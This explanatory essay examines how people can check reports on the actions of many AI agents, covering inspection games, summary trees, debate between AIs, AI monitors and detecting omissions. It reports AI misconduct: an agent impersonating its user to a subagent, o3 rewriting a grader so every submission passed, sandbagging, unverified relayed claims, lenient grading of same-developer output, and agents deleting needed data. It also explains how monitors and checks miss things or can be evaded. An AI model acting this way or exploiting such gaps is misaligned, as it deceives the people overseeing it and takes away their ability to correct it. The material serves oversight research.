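If the penalty is 20 times the gain, inspecting a random 5% of the time is enough to remove the incentive to violate. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) adds the possibility that an inspection fails to catch the violator. In the simple game, an inspector whose inspections miss half of the violations would have to inspect twice as often, 10% of the time. These rates are hard to apply to AI agents because nobody knows what would count as a gain or a penalty for one, but the chance of selection doesn't depend on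 either.

A checker with a limited number of inspections has a further problem, because the other side can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who must spread a few inspections over a longer period. Suppose there is one inspection for five nights, and a violator loses as much by being caught as they gain from a successful violation. The inspector's best plan is to inspect on each of the first four nights with a probability of one in six, and on the last night with a probability of one in three. The last night needs more weight because the violator's best trick is to wait until the inspection has happened and then act freely.

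Announcing the plan can help. In von Stengel's model, if the inspector can commit to the random schedule, the other player acts legally for as long as any inspections remain. A manager could likewise tell everyone how many transcripts checkers will draw at random each morning, but not which ones.

The manager can avoid the counting problem because the record remains available afterwards. On Friday, checkers can still sample Monday's actions, so an agent can't rely on an earlier day going unchecked. This fails if the agent can delete entries from the record.

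## Drilling down from a summary, and letting a second AI choose where to look

A random sample needs 9.5 million checks for a 95% chance of including one omitted action. A manager can reach a particular action after very few checks by drilling down through the levels of summaries beneath the account, or by having a second AI read the record and tell them which action to open.

### A tree of summaries

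Suppose an AI writes one summary for every 25 actions, then one for every 25 of those summaries, and so on. Five levels cover 25⁵ = 9,765,625 actions, nearly all of the day's actions. The lowest level has 390,625 summaries, the next three have 15,625, 625 and 25, and the top level is the manager's report.

To trace a statement in the report, the manager reads the 25 summaries directly beneath it and picks the one the statement came from. They then read the 25 summaries beneath that one, and continue until they reach a group of 25 actions. The path is 125 items long and takes a little over ten hours to read at five minutes per item. If the company grew 25-fold, the path would be only 25 items longer.

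Drilling down checks some statements better than others. If the report says that an agent moved the customer database to a new server, the manager can trace that statement to the commands that moved it and see whether they worked. If it says that agents closed at least 99% of tickets correctly, the manager reaches only 25 of the many actions behind the claim and didn't pick them at random, so checking it still requires a larger, random sample.

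### Following a wrong total to its source

Drill-down works best with totals. Suppose the account lists $3,000,000 in refunds for the day, but the bank's figure is $3,042,000. The checker splits the day into 25 periods and compares the account's subtotal for each one with the bank's. If the two differ in only one period, the checker splits that period into 25 again. Four rounds, or 100 comparisons, are enough to single out one of the day's 30,000 refunds. A program can make the comparisons, so a person only has to look at the refund they identify.

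This depends on the bank's figures. Without them, the checker can only test whether the subtotals in the AI's account add up, which catches arithmetic errors but not a subtotal that the AI invented and included in the sum. If every sum works and the total is still wrong, the checker can't tell which of the 25 branches to examine.

Subtotals can also match when errors cancel out, as when one refund is $500 too high and another in the same period is $500 too low. *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022), a paper on blockchains, describes a search without this weakness. Each party stores its data in a Merkle tree, in which every entry has a hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) and each higher hash is computed from the hashes below it. Changing any entry changes every hash above it. When two parties' trees differ, the checker compares the hashes one level down,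 descends into the first one that differs, and continues until it reaches the disputed entry. The company could use the same search to find where two copies of its record first differ.

Written summaries don't follow a rule like this. A list of 25 subtotals has one correct sum, but 25 notes about agents' work have many acceptable summaries, all of which leave out most of the detail. A summary that leaves out the deleted backup is still consistent with the notes beneath it, so the checker has no mismatch to follow.

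### Loss at every level

The deletion of the backup is among the actions at the bottom of the tree, but nothing in the report the manager reads leads there. A manager who reads about tickets, refunds and invoices will open the branches on those subjects.

The summary at any level could have omitted the deletion. If each summary keeps 90% of the material facts in the items beneath it, independently of the other summaries, then 0.9⁵ = 59% of the material facts survive five levels and reach the report. A manager who reads every summary at one level, instead of following one path down, recovers the facts that were omitted above that level.

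| Level read in full | Items | Time at five minutes each | Material facts it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report | 1 | 5 minutes | 59% |
| First level below it | 25 | 2 hours | 66% |
| Second | 625 | 52 hours | 73% |
| Third | 15,625 | 1,300 hours | 81% |
| Fourth | 390,625 | 16 working years | 90% |
| The actions | 9,765,625 | 407 working years | 100% |

Reading all 25 summaries directly beneath the report is a good use of two hours, but following a single path further down adds almost nothing. If the manager picks a branch at random at each level, reading the other 100 items on the path raises the share of material facts they find from 65.6% to 65.9%, because a lost fact is nearly always in a branch they did not open.

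For 95% of material facts to reach the report, each of the five levels would have to keep 99%. A flatter tree has fewer levels where facts can be lost. Three levels with 215 items per summary also cover almost 10 million actions, and if each level kept 90% of the facts, 73% would reach the top. But an AI summarizing 215 items at once will probably drop more of them than an AI summarizing 25.

The losses may not be independent, either. If the same model writes every summary and always identifies the same 90% of material facts as important, those facts could all reach the report while the other 10% disappear at the lowest level. The total loss would be smaller, but it would consist entirely of the kinds of fact the model misses.

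Trees are much better at showing events that happen repeatedly. If an event has a 59% chance of reaching the report, and it happens three times in separate branches, there is a 93% chance that at least one instance reaches it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a tree of this kind to look for recurring and rare behaviour in the training of Claude Opus 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that an older Claude model recursively summarised about 1.5 million training episodes, and that reviewers worked from the summaries and the transcripts beneath them. The clearest problem they found was that the model repeatedly stated answers more confidently than its private reasoning could support. Claude models also read about 400 transcripts in full, one in 3,750, and a person examined the noteworthy claims. If those 400 were a random sample and a behaviour appeared in none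 of them, it could still have occurred in as many as about 11,000 episodes. The system card doesn't give the loss at each level of the tree, so the 90% used here is an assumption.

### Claims that pass upwards unchecked

False statements can also move up the tree. The Opus 5 system card says the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". It bases this on internal reports and preliminary measurements and doesn't say how often this happens. In the same card, Anthropic's automated tests found that Opus 5 left out important facts much less often than earlier models, but those tests had limited coverage of work with several agents.

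If a lead agent repeats what its subagent told it, a manager who drills down finds the same statement at two levels and may mistake the copy for independent confirmation. In a tree where every level relays the one below, five matching statements are no stronger evidence than one. The manager has to compare the lowest summary with the actions themselves.

Messages can also change as they pass down to subagents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a case in which a subagent refused to post a code review because it had no direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent and wrote to it posing as the user, claiming to have written the review personally. The user had typed only the word "post". A checker who read the new subagent's transcript would have found what looked like the user's explicit permission. A safeguard blocked the command,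 and Anthropic saw attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

The bank's figures gave the checker a second version of the facts to compare with the account. A second AI that works through the same record can provide one too. Computer scientists use this idea in refereed delegation, which lets someone with a weak computer rely on two stronger ones that they don't trust. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a version by Canetti and colleagues:

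1. Two parties run the same program from the same starting point, and each reports a hash of the computer's final state.
2. If the hashes match, there is no dispute. If they differ, a referee asks both parties for the hash halfway through.
3. If the halfway hashes match, the parties diverged in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. The referee keeps halving until only one step is left, before which the parties agree and after which they don't.
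4. The referee carries out that one step and sees who is right.

For a program with 10 million steps, the search takes 24 rounds. *BitVMX* (2024), which brings this kind of dispute to the Bitcoin network, splits the steps into more than two parts in each round. With n parts, l rounds cover nˡ steps, so five rounds with 25 parts cover 9,765,625 steps. The arithmetic is the same as for the tree of summaries, but here the referee uses a mismatch to decide which branch to take.

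The manager can use this method to check the claim that the agents paid 212 supplier invoices. Suppose a second AI counts 211. Both AIs give their counts for each half of the day, then repeatedly halve the period in which they differ and count again. Within 24 rounds they reach one action that only the first AI counted, a payment that the bank rejected. The manager has looked at one action instead of 212. If both AIs had counted the rejected payment, their totals would have matched and the manager would have had no reason to investigate.

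In *Refereed Learning* (2025), the checker leaves nearly all lookups to two AIs. Both answer each question about the data, and the checker accepts their answer when they agree. The first time they disagree, the checker looks up that answer itself, learns which AI gave a false one, and relies on the other from then on.

This works if one of the two AIs is always right. But suppose one AI misjudges 1% of tickets and the other 5%, independently of each other. When they first disagree, there is a 16% chance that the better AI made the mistake, and the checker would then drop the better AI. Looking up every disagreement is safer. On a sample of 666 tickets, the two would disagree about 39 times, and checking those tickets takes just over three hours, instead of 55 for the whole sample. Both would be wrong, and so agree, on about one ticket in 2,000, or more if they tend to make the same mistakes.

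### A rival who names the omission

A referee can't check an account in words by rerunning a step, because the account isn't the output of a fixed program. In AI safety via debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers and break the question into smaller ones until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a large code change. One AI writes the code, and a second claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second picks out one step, a call to a library (ready-made code), and says the library doesn't work as the first claims. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge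 only has to look up which version the live system runs.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes down every intermediate result of a computation. The other, Bob, either accepts it or names one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, then checks Alice's result for that step against the two values that went into it:

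bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(number of steps in the computation) + 3

Searching for omissions means computing the OR of 10 million values, and a checker without help has to read all of them to be certain of the answer. Computing the OR takes 9,999,999 steps that each combine two values, so a judge with two debaters reads at most 27 bits, 24 of which are Bob's choice of step. No debate can do much better, because the judge must read at least 24 bits for any function that depends on all 10 million values.

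In the running example, the AI that wrote the account claims that the account leaves out nothing material, and its rival replies with the number of the action that deleted the backup. The manager needs five minutes to open that action and see that the account doesn't mention it. If the rival names a harmless action instead, the manager can see that just as quickly.

### What the rival has to do

The rival still has to do the search, and the lower bound of N queries now applies to it instead of the manager. The method therefore saves people's time but uses more computing time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their result for debaters who have unlimited computing power and know everything about the input. In practice, a rival may have read only part of the record, or none of it.

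METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report using only the report itself. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review "relatively lightweight" and expect future reviews to have different terms. Reviewers who see only a report can find contradictions and weak arguments in it, but they can't name an event it leaves out unless they know of it from elsewhere.

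A rival that chooses which parts of the record to read can miss things in the same way as a manager drilling down. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had reached real outside systems during security tests. Because there were so many transcripts, the company used AI agents to search about 141,000 in which a model might have had internet access. The agents overlooked another set in which models also had internet access. Anthropic noticed this set in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other cases as serious.

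A rival can prove an omission by naming it, but its silence is much weaker evidence that nothing is missing. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the report leaves out something material. If the rival would find such an omission 90% of the time and reports nothing, the chance falls to 9%. If it would find one only half the time, the chance is still 33%.

The rival also needs an incentive to expose the fault. Debate is designed to create one by making one AI's gain the other's loss, but a company that asks a second AI to review a report sets up no such contest. Two AIs from the same developer may also go easy on each other. In tests reported in the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card, Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, which no Claude model since Opus 4.7 had done.

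Even an honest rival may have other aims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules, tell the truth and still use the debate to reveal information it shouldn't. A rival that has read the company's whole record has seen credentials and customer data, and it could repeat them while making its case. A rival rewarded for exposing any omission could also expose a minor one and not mention the backup.

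If the rival earns a reward for every omission it names, it may name far too many. The manager needs about 17 hours to check 200 suggestions, which is time worth spending if one of them is the backup. But 10,000 suggestions would take 833 hours. The company can limit this by having the rival rank its suggestions and by reducing its reward for each one the manager rejects.

Finally, the rival has to show that the action it names is material. People seem to agree more about an action that someone has already picked out, which helps the manager. But the AI that wrote the account can argue back. It might say that the deleted backup didn't matter because there was another copy. If the rival replies that the other copy is empty, the manager can open it and see. Not every argument about importance ends in a fact that the manager can check.

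### Arguments that nobody can pin down

Suppose the account's author says instead that the deletion was harmless because the company could rebuild the database from 6,000 other files. The rival is confident that the rebuild would fail because of a gap somewhere in those files, but it can't find the gap. The manager hears a detailed argument for the author's claim and only a general suspicion against it.

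This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard ones, so that an honest opponent who knows the argument is wrong can't locate the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in the prover-estimator paper that such arguments arose naturally in Barnes's experiments, so the problem can occur even if nobody sets out to create it.

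One solution is to require the full argument in writing. In doubly-efficient debate, from 2024, the debaters write out every step in a form that a person could judge. An honest debater can then always win without far more computing power than its opponent. At the company, the account's author would give a reason for leaving out each of the 10 million actions, and the rival would pick the weakest reason. The manager would still read only one reason, but the author would have to write all of them. The method also covers fewer kinds of problem than the original form of debate.

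Prover-estimator debate avoids writing out everything. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice's argument is so complicated that neither of them can find the flaw, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't show that any particular probability is unreasonable. Alice therefore loses, whereas Bob would have lost in the older form of debate.

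In the backup example, Bob would give a low probability to the claim that the 6,000 files are complete. Alice would need good evidence, such as a successful test of the rebuild, to show that he is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average, with computing effort comparable to hers. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly affect the conclusion. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the earlier definition of stability.

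A claim that nothing is missing seems to fit this condition poorly. Suppose Alice divides the record into 25 parts and claims that each part contains no omission. If each claim is independently 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 78%. If each is 97% likely, the chance is only 47%. A drop of two percentage points per part is enough to make the conclusion more likely false than true, and dividing each part into 25 more makes the conclusion even more sensitive to such changes.

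If Alice can't find a stable argument, she loses even when she is right, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety. For the manager, this means such a debate could often expose a false claim of completeness but might rarely confirm a true one.

### AI critics in practice

Most experiments on debate have used language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see "some positive signs" in these experiments that debate makes judgements on standard datasets more accurate. But those datasets come with questions and known answers, whereas a critic of the manager's report would have to work out what to ask.

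Anthropic has tried something closer to this on drafts of its own system cards. Before publishing the Opus 5 system card in July 2026, it gave a near-final draft of the part on Opus 5's behaviour to a different model, Mythos 5, and asked whether the draft materially misrepresented anything or left out important concerns. Mythos 5 could also direct subagents and read many of the company's internal discussion channels.

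Mythos 5 found no claim that misrepresented the internal findings it checked, although it noted a few inconsistencies between sections. Its two main criticisms were that the draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, and that the draft understated how often the model made confident claims and later took them back. The finding about relayed claims came from this review. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable", revised the draft and said it planned to test work with several agents in future.

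Mythos 5 also reviewed a near-final draft for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, whose system card Anthropic published on 1 September. The numbers it spot-checked matched the underlying data, and it said its reservations were about "selection rather than accuracy". Staff had internally grouped two observations with a reported security incident, but the draft covered those two only in aggregate. It also left out one borderline test result and some known gaps in the tests. Mythos 5 judged that none of this was a material misrepresentation.

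Anthropic replied that it needed permission from outside partners to describe the two observations, and that it considered them less worrying than the reported incident. It said the borderline result was within the noise, and that the gaps mostly concerned behaviour too rare for any feasible number of tests to measure. These replies may be right, but Anthropic both wrote the report and judged what mattered, and readers can't examine the observations themselves.

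The September system card lists work with several agents as a possible blind spot. In the tests, one AI plays the other agents, which may not reproduce how real groups of agents behave. Later that month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced broader tests, including longer tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but acknowledged that they still had limits.

In these two reviews, the critic found the statements mostly accurate and pointed out omissions, which checking the stated claims could not have revealed. But Mythos 5 compared the drafts with what employees had discussed, not with everything the models had done. It could notice that the company had left out a known problem, but probably not one that nobody at the company had seen.

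Nobody knows how many omissions Mythos 5 overlooked, because neither draft came with a list of its omissions. A company can measure how often its own critic misses omissions by removing material facts from finished reports and asking the critic to find what is missing. If the critic finds all of 59 such omissions, the company can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of omissions of that kind.

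## Having AI read the whole record

A critic that reads only part of the record can miss problems in the rest. Models read much faster than people, so the company could have one read all 10,000 transcripts every night and flag those that a person should open. The cost of running the model would then grow with the amount of text, and the cost of human review with the number of flags.

In the failed runs that *SearchAuditor* describes, a message averaged about 900 tokens. At 1,000 tokens per action, the company's record for one day is 10 billion tokens. If a model costs $1 per million tokens to run, reading that record once costs $10,000, and the cost grows in proportion to the number of actions. That is expensive for a daily report, but far less than paying people for 417 working years.

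A model that reads every transcript can also miss connections between them. Each is about a million tokens long, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* recommends splitting long transcripts because models often struggle with them. A model that sees one piece at a time can't connect a new supplier in one transcript with a payment to it in another. The company could sort the record by supplier and have the model read it again, for another $10,000.

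### Eight real problems among 500 flags

Suppose something bad happened in 10 of the 10,000 transcripts, and the model flags 80% of the bad transcripts and 5% of the good ones. It then flags 8 bad transcripts and about 500 good ones. A person who opens all 508 finds a real problem in about one of every 63.

If p is the share of transcripts that are bad, r is the model's recall and f is its false-alarm rate, then:

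share of flags that are real = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

| Bad transcripts among 10,000 | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Review time at 20 minutes a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% | 169 hours |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% | 192 hours |
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% | 417 hours |

Twenty minutes is what Pisupati and colleagues' annotators needed for a pre-flagged customer-service run.

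In the first row, nearly all of the 169 hours are spent checking false flags. This is still a better use of time than opening transcripts at random, because a reviewer would have to open about 2,600 for a 95% chance of finding even one of the ten.

The number of false flags grows with the record, though. If the company grew tenfold and still had only 10 bad transcripts, people would need to find the same 8 real flags among about 5,000 false ones. For half of the flags to be real at the company's present size, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08%. The rate would have to be even lower if the AI judged single actions instead of transcripts, because wrongly flagging one action in 1,000 would produce 10,000 false flags a day.

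A second model could filter the first one's flags. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it keeps about 6 of the 8 real flags and 25 of the 500 false ones, and a person can review these in about ten hours. But the company then catches only 64% of the bad transcripts. The filter will also remove fewer false flags if the two models tend to be wrong about the same transcripts, as models from the same developer often are.

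### AI auditors and METR's labelled transcripts

These error rates are realistic for some kinds of misbehaviour. In October 2025, METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection of logs from leading models working on its test tasks. People had labelled some of the logs for misbehaviour, and METR tested how well AI auditors found the same cases. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran those tests in October 2026 with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had also used, and three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

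The auditors were tested on reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

In one case of reward hacking, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solves a programming problem. It found that it shared a code library with the grading program, and rewrote the scoring function so that every submission passed. All the auditors agreed with the human label. This was probably one of the easier cases, because o3 had explained the trick in its private reasoning.

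The sandbagging cases are more artificial because researchers typically produce them by telling a model to sabotage a task and then editing that instruction out of its reasoning. Auditors may do better or worse on an agent that sandbags without being told to.

Two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label any of the logs. Hall and Thompson kept METR's prompt to make the results comparable, and they suspect a different prompt would have worked. A company that scans its whole record should still count refusals, because the transcripts a model refuses to judge are probably not a random sample.

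When Hall and Thompson tried to catch more of the real cases, they had to sift through more false alarms. They conclude that it isn't feasible to catch nearly all bad behaviour with the models they tested, but that the models are extremely useful for estimating how common it is.

Estimating is easier because someone who knows the error rates can correct a total without knowing which flags are wrong. If the model flags a share q of the transcripts:

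estimated share of bad transcripts = (q − f) / (r − f)

When 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts are bad, the model flags 12.5% of all the transcripts, and the formula gives (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 10%. This is the correct share of bad transcripts, even though more than a third of the flags are false.

It works much less well for rare behaviour. Suppose the company believes the model's false-alarm rate is 5%, but it is really 5.1%. The estimate for the common behaviour rises only from 10% to 10.1%. With only 10 bad transcripts, the estimate for the rare behaviour more than doubles, from 0.1% to 0.23%. If the real rate were 4.9%, the estimate for the rare behaviour would be negative.

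### Scanning for known and unknown problems

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. CAISI (2025) had run too many evaluations for people to read every transcript, so it built a system in which AI reviewers look for cheating by the agents being tested. On one benchmark, for example, agents had found the answers to hacking challenges online.

Each reviewer gets the transcript, a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, and details of the task, such as the intended solution. It returns a justification, the numbers of the relevant messages, and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Three different models review each transcript. In the published results, a detection counts if their average confidence is at least 5.

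CAISI found it useful to start with "overzealous" reviewers and then reduce the false alarms, because people can't learn from behaviour that the reviewers never flag. The reviewers also needed context. They struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, and they flagged legitimate solutions as cheating until CAISI showed them the intended solution. Giving the agents clearer rules also reduced false alarms.

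For the company, this means showing the reviewer the refund policy and each agent's instructions along with the transcript. The extra tokens add to the machine cost, but dealing with false flags costs far more.

According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, several of these lessons went into *Seven simple steps*. That guide gives an example of why a keyword search can't replace a model. Its researchers looked for runs in which an agent had refused its task by searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". They found a few cases, but reading the transcripts showed that agents refuse in many other ways. Scanning models also make mistakes, and sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, so the guide suggests having them cite the relevant passage. It also advises testing a scanner against human labels, including labels for transcripts it didn't flag,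 and testing it again whenever its model changes.

CAISI knew roughly what it was looking for, but the manager wants to hear about any decision that mattered, and nobody can list all of those beforehand. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark for this broader task. One part uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. An AI monitor sees only what happened before the objection and has to pick out the decision that the user should check. In one example, an agent cleaning up after a session deletes saved data that the user needed to keep.

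The eight models Sun and colleagues tested did not do this reliably. No score was above 0.61 on three measures that run from 0 to 1. Organising the log beforehand helped in most cases. A fixed program, without using a model, linked each request to the actions that followed and the agent's reply, and Claude Sonnet 5 then improved from 0.48 to 0.60 on one measure. The right answers come from users' objections, so the test leaves out any decision that the users never noticed.

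### Whether models notice what is missing

A model checking the manager's report has to find the deleted backup in the transcript and also notice that the report doesn't mention it.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed code changes, and averaged 2,700 tokens. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6%. No model scored more than 40% on the code changes.

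The researchers also gave three of the models the opposite task, finding lines that had been added instead of removed. All three scored nearly 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. Their scores on the omission task were 56.9% lower on average. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single omission would be hard for them to find.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to link one piece of text to another, because a gap contains no text to link to. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. A checker can't add these markers without already knowing where the gaps are.

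These models are from 2025 or earlier, and 2025 models still top the leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*. Newer ones probably score higher. An agent that can run code could solve the task with a short program that compares the two texts line by line. But the manager's report is a summary in different words, so that program would mark almost every line as missing.

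More recent evidence suggests that the difficulty goes beyond copied text. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI review answer keys, which list every acceptable answer to a question. Some keys contained planted wrong answers, and others lacked some of the right ones. The reviewer flagged the planted answers 30 percentage points more often than it raised false alarms on correct keys. For missing answers the difference was only 9 points, small enough to be chance.

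Chen and colleagues also found that models can list answers almost as well as they judge them when a short rule defines what belongs on the list. Models that had struggled to list the answers got nearly perfect scores when asked to write the rule as a program. A program could enforce "the report must mention every refund above $10,000," but not "the report must mention everything important."

### Clinical notes with one fact removed

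AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note, and a second model often checks the draft against the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measures what such checkers miss, using 500 pairs of notes that are identical except for one planted error. In 298 pairs the researchers removed a fact, and in the other 202 they added or changed something.

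They couldn't use clinicians' own notes as the correct versions because all 98 that they examined differed from the transcript in at least one material way, most often by omitting a fact. Instead, they had a model list the facts in each transcript, repaired the notes to match the list, and then removed one fact at a time. Their attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed verification 44% of the time, mostly because the note still contained the fact somewhere else or no longer read naturally.

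The researchers tried eight designs for the checker, one for each combination of three choices. The checker either checked only that the transcript supported the note, or also looked for missing information. It either answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It ran either once, or eight times with the results combined.

The main measure, paired discrimination, is the chance that the checker scores the flawed note below the intact version of the same note, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

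In real use a checker has no intact version of the note to compare with, and the results on single notes were worse. The two yes-or-no designs that asked about missing information flagged 40% and 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the intact ones. The best design that gave scores caught 8.3% of the omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6.5%.

Rewording the instructions, combining several votes and having a program search for better prompts did not solve the problem. The choice of model and the amount of reasoning mattered more. The eight designs used a GPT model that answered without reasoning first. On a smaller set of notes, giving one of the designs a large reasoning budget raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A Gemini model caught about 20% of the omissions in single notes, with a false alarm rate between 1% and 4%, but it was still much better at finding additions.

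Human reviewers may not have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they found only a quarter to a third of each.

### Listing the facts first

"Is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to look at. "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" is a question that it can answer by searching the note. Fox and colleagues found that detection improved when they replaced the first kind of question with many of the second kind. Their method works like this:

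1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It finds about 39 per consultation.
2. Another call removes unsupported and duplicate facts, and grades the rest by how serious it would be to leave them out.
3. The checker looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded "critical" is absent.

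They also tested having the model list and check the facts in a single prompt, with a large reasoning budget.

| Method | Omissions caught | Critical omissions caught | False alarms | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The single prompt catches more at a tenth of the price, but it flags a problem only by giving a low score. The separate steps identify the missing fact, so a person can check the flag in moments instead of rereading the consultation.

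Having the list accounts for only about a third of the improvement. The rest comes from asking for a separate verdict on each fact. How the system combines the verdicts also matters, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. On the smaller set of notes, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

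Even these methods miss most omissions, especially when the main statement of a fact is missing from the note but another mention remains. Of the 57 such omissions, the separate steps caught none and the single prompt caught four. The methods might similarly miss a deleted backup if an account mentions only "routine storage clean-up".

False alarms rose to 22.4% for the separate steps and 44.2% for the single prompt when Fox and colleagues moved from constructed notes to notes from three commercial scribes. Some of these alarms may have been justified, because real notes often lack several things that a strict reader would want. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold, it caught 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. A company using such a checker would have to calibrate it on its own transcripts.

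### The cost of listing 10 million actions

The separate steps cost $0.45 for about 39 facts, or just over a cent per fact. If each of the company's 10 million actions counted as one fact, listing, grading and checking them all would cost about $115,000 a day. The single prompt, at a tenth of the price, would cost about $12,000. These figures are rough because Fox and colleagues measured the prices on medical consultations.

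The system wrongly flagged three of 112 intact notes after checking about 38 facts in each, or about one false flag per 1,400 facts. At that rate, checking 10 million facts a day would produce about 7,000 false flags. Reviewing them would take a person nearly 600 hours, even though each flag names the missing fact.

Even with cheaper models, nearly all of the flags for omitted actions would be useless. A doctor's note should contain nearly all of the critical facts from a consultation, but the manager's report rightly leaves out almost every action. Someone would first have to pick out the material actions, which is the judgement the manager needed help with.

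Fox and colleagues spent 71% of the cost of the separate steps on the call that grades the facts. Without a written standard, two leading models barely agreed on how serious each fact was (a kappa of 0.18). With a written rubric, two models from different developers reached 0.66, although on a different set of facts. A doctor on the research team later graded ten facts that the system had flagged as critical. The doctor agreed that one was critical at first, and six after seeing more context, but thought all ten mattered.

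The method is better suited to the lowest level of a large system, where it can compare each agent's note with that agent's own transcript. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 2.7%, people would have to check about 270 false flags a day. Facts the notes had left out could then go into the higher-level summaries, but those summaries would still lack events that no single transcript shows.

Another way to save money is to have a large model judge only some of the items. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 5,000 hospital stays, and the summaries clinicians had written, to train a small model to predict which sentences in a record a clinician would include. For a new patient, the small model ranks every sentence, and a large model checks only the top 100 against the AI-written summary.

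This costs between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary, about a sixth of the cost of having a large model score every sentence. The small model also found more omissions. Two clinicians reviewed the ten candidates that each method ranked highest for each of 25 hospital stays. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary for the small model and 3.3 for the large one. The study doesn't show how many omissions both methods missed.

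The large model makes 100 checks however long the record is, so its cost doesn't grow. But an average hospital stay in the study had about 580 sentences, and the top 100 covered one in six of them. In the company's record, 100 checks would cover one action in 100,000. Hospitals have decades of summaries that people wrote, whereas the company's past reports come from an AI. A small model trained on those reports would learn to ignore the same things the AI ignores. If no agent had ever deleted the only backup, the small model would have no example of it.

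### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

For estimating how common something is, an AI reader doesn't have to be accurate, as long as people check enough of its work to measure its errors. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts contain a breach of company rules. The AI, with its 80% recall and 5% false alarms, flags 1,250 of the 10,000, or 12.5%. People then label 400 transcripts, picked at random. In a typical sample they find 40 breaches, while the AI has flagged 50 transcripts (32 correctly and 18 wrongly) and missed 8 breaches. The AI's count in the sample is 10 too high, which is 2.5% of 400, so:

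estimate = AI's rate on all transcripts + (people's rate − AI's rate) on the sample = 12.5% + (10% − 12.5%) = 10%

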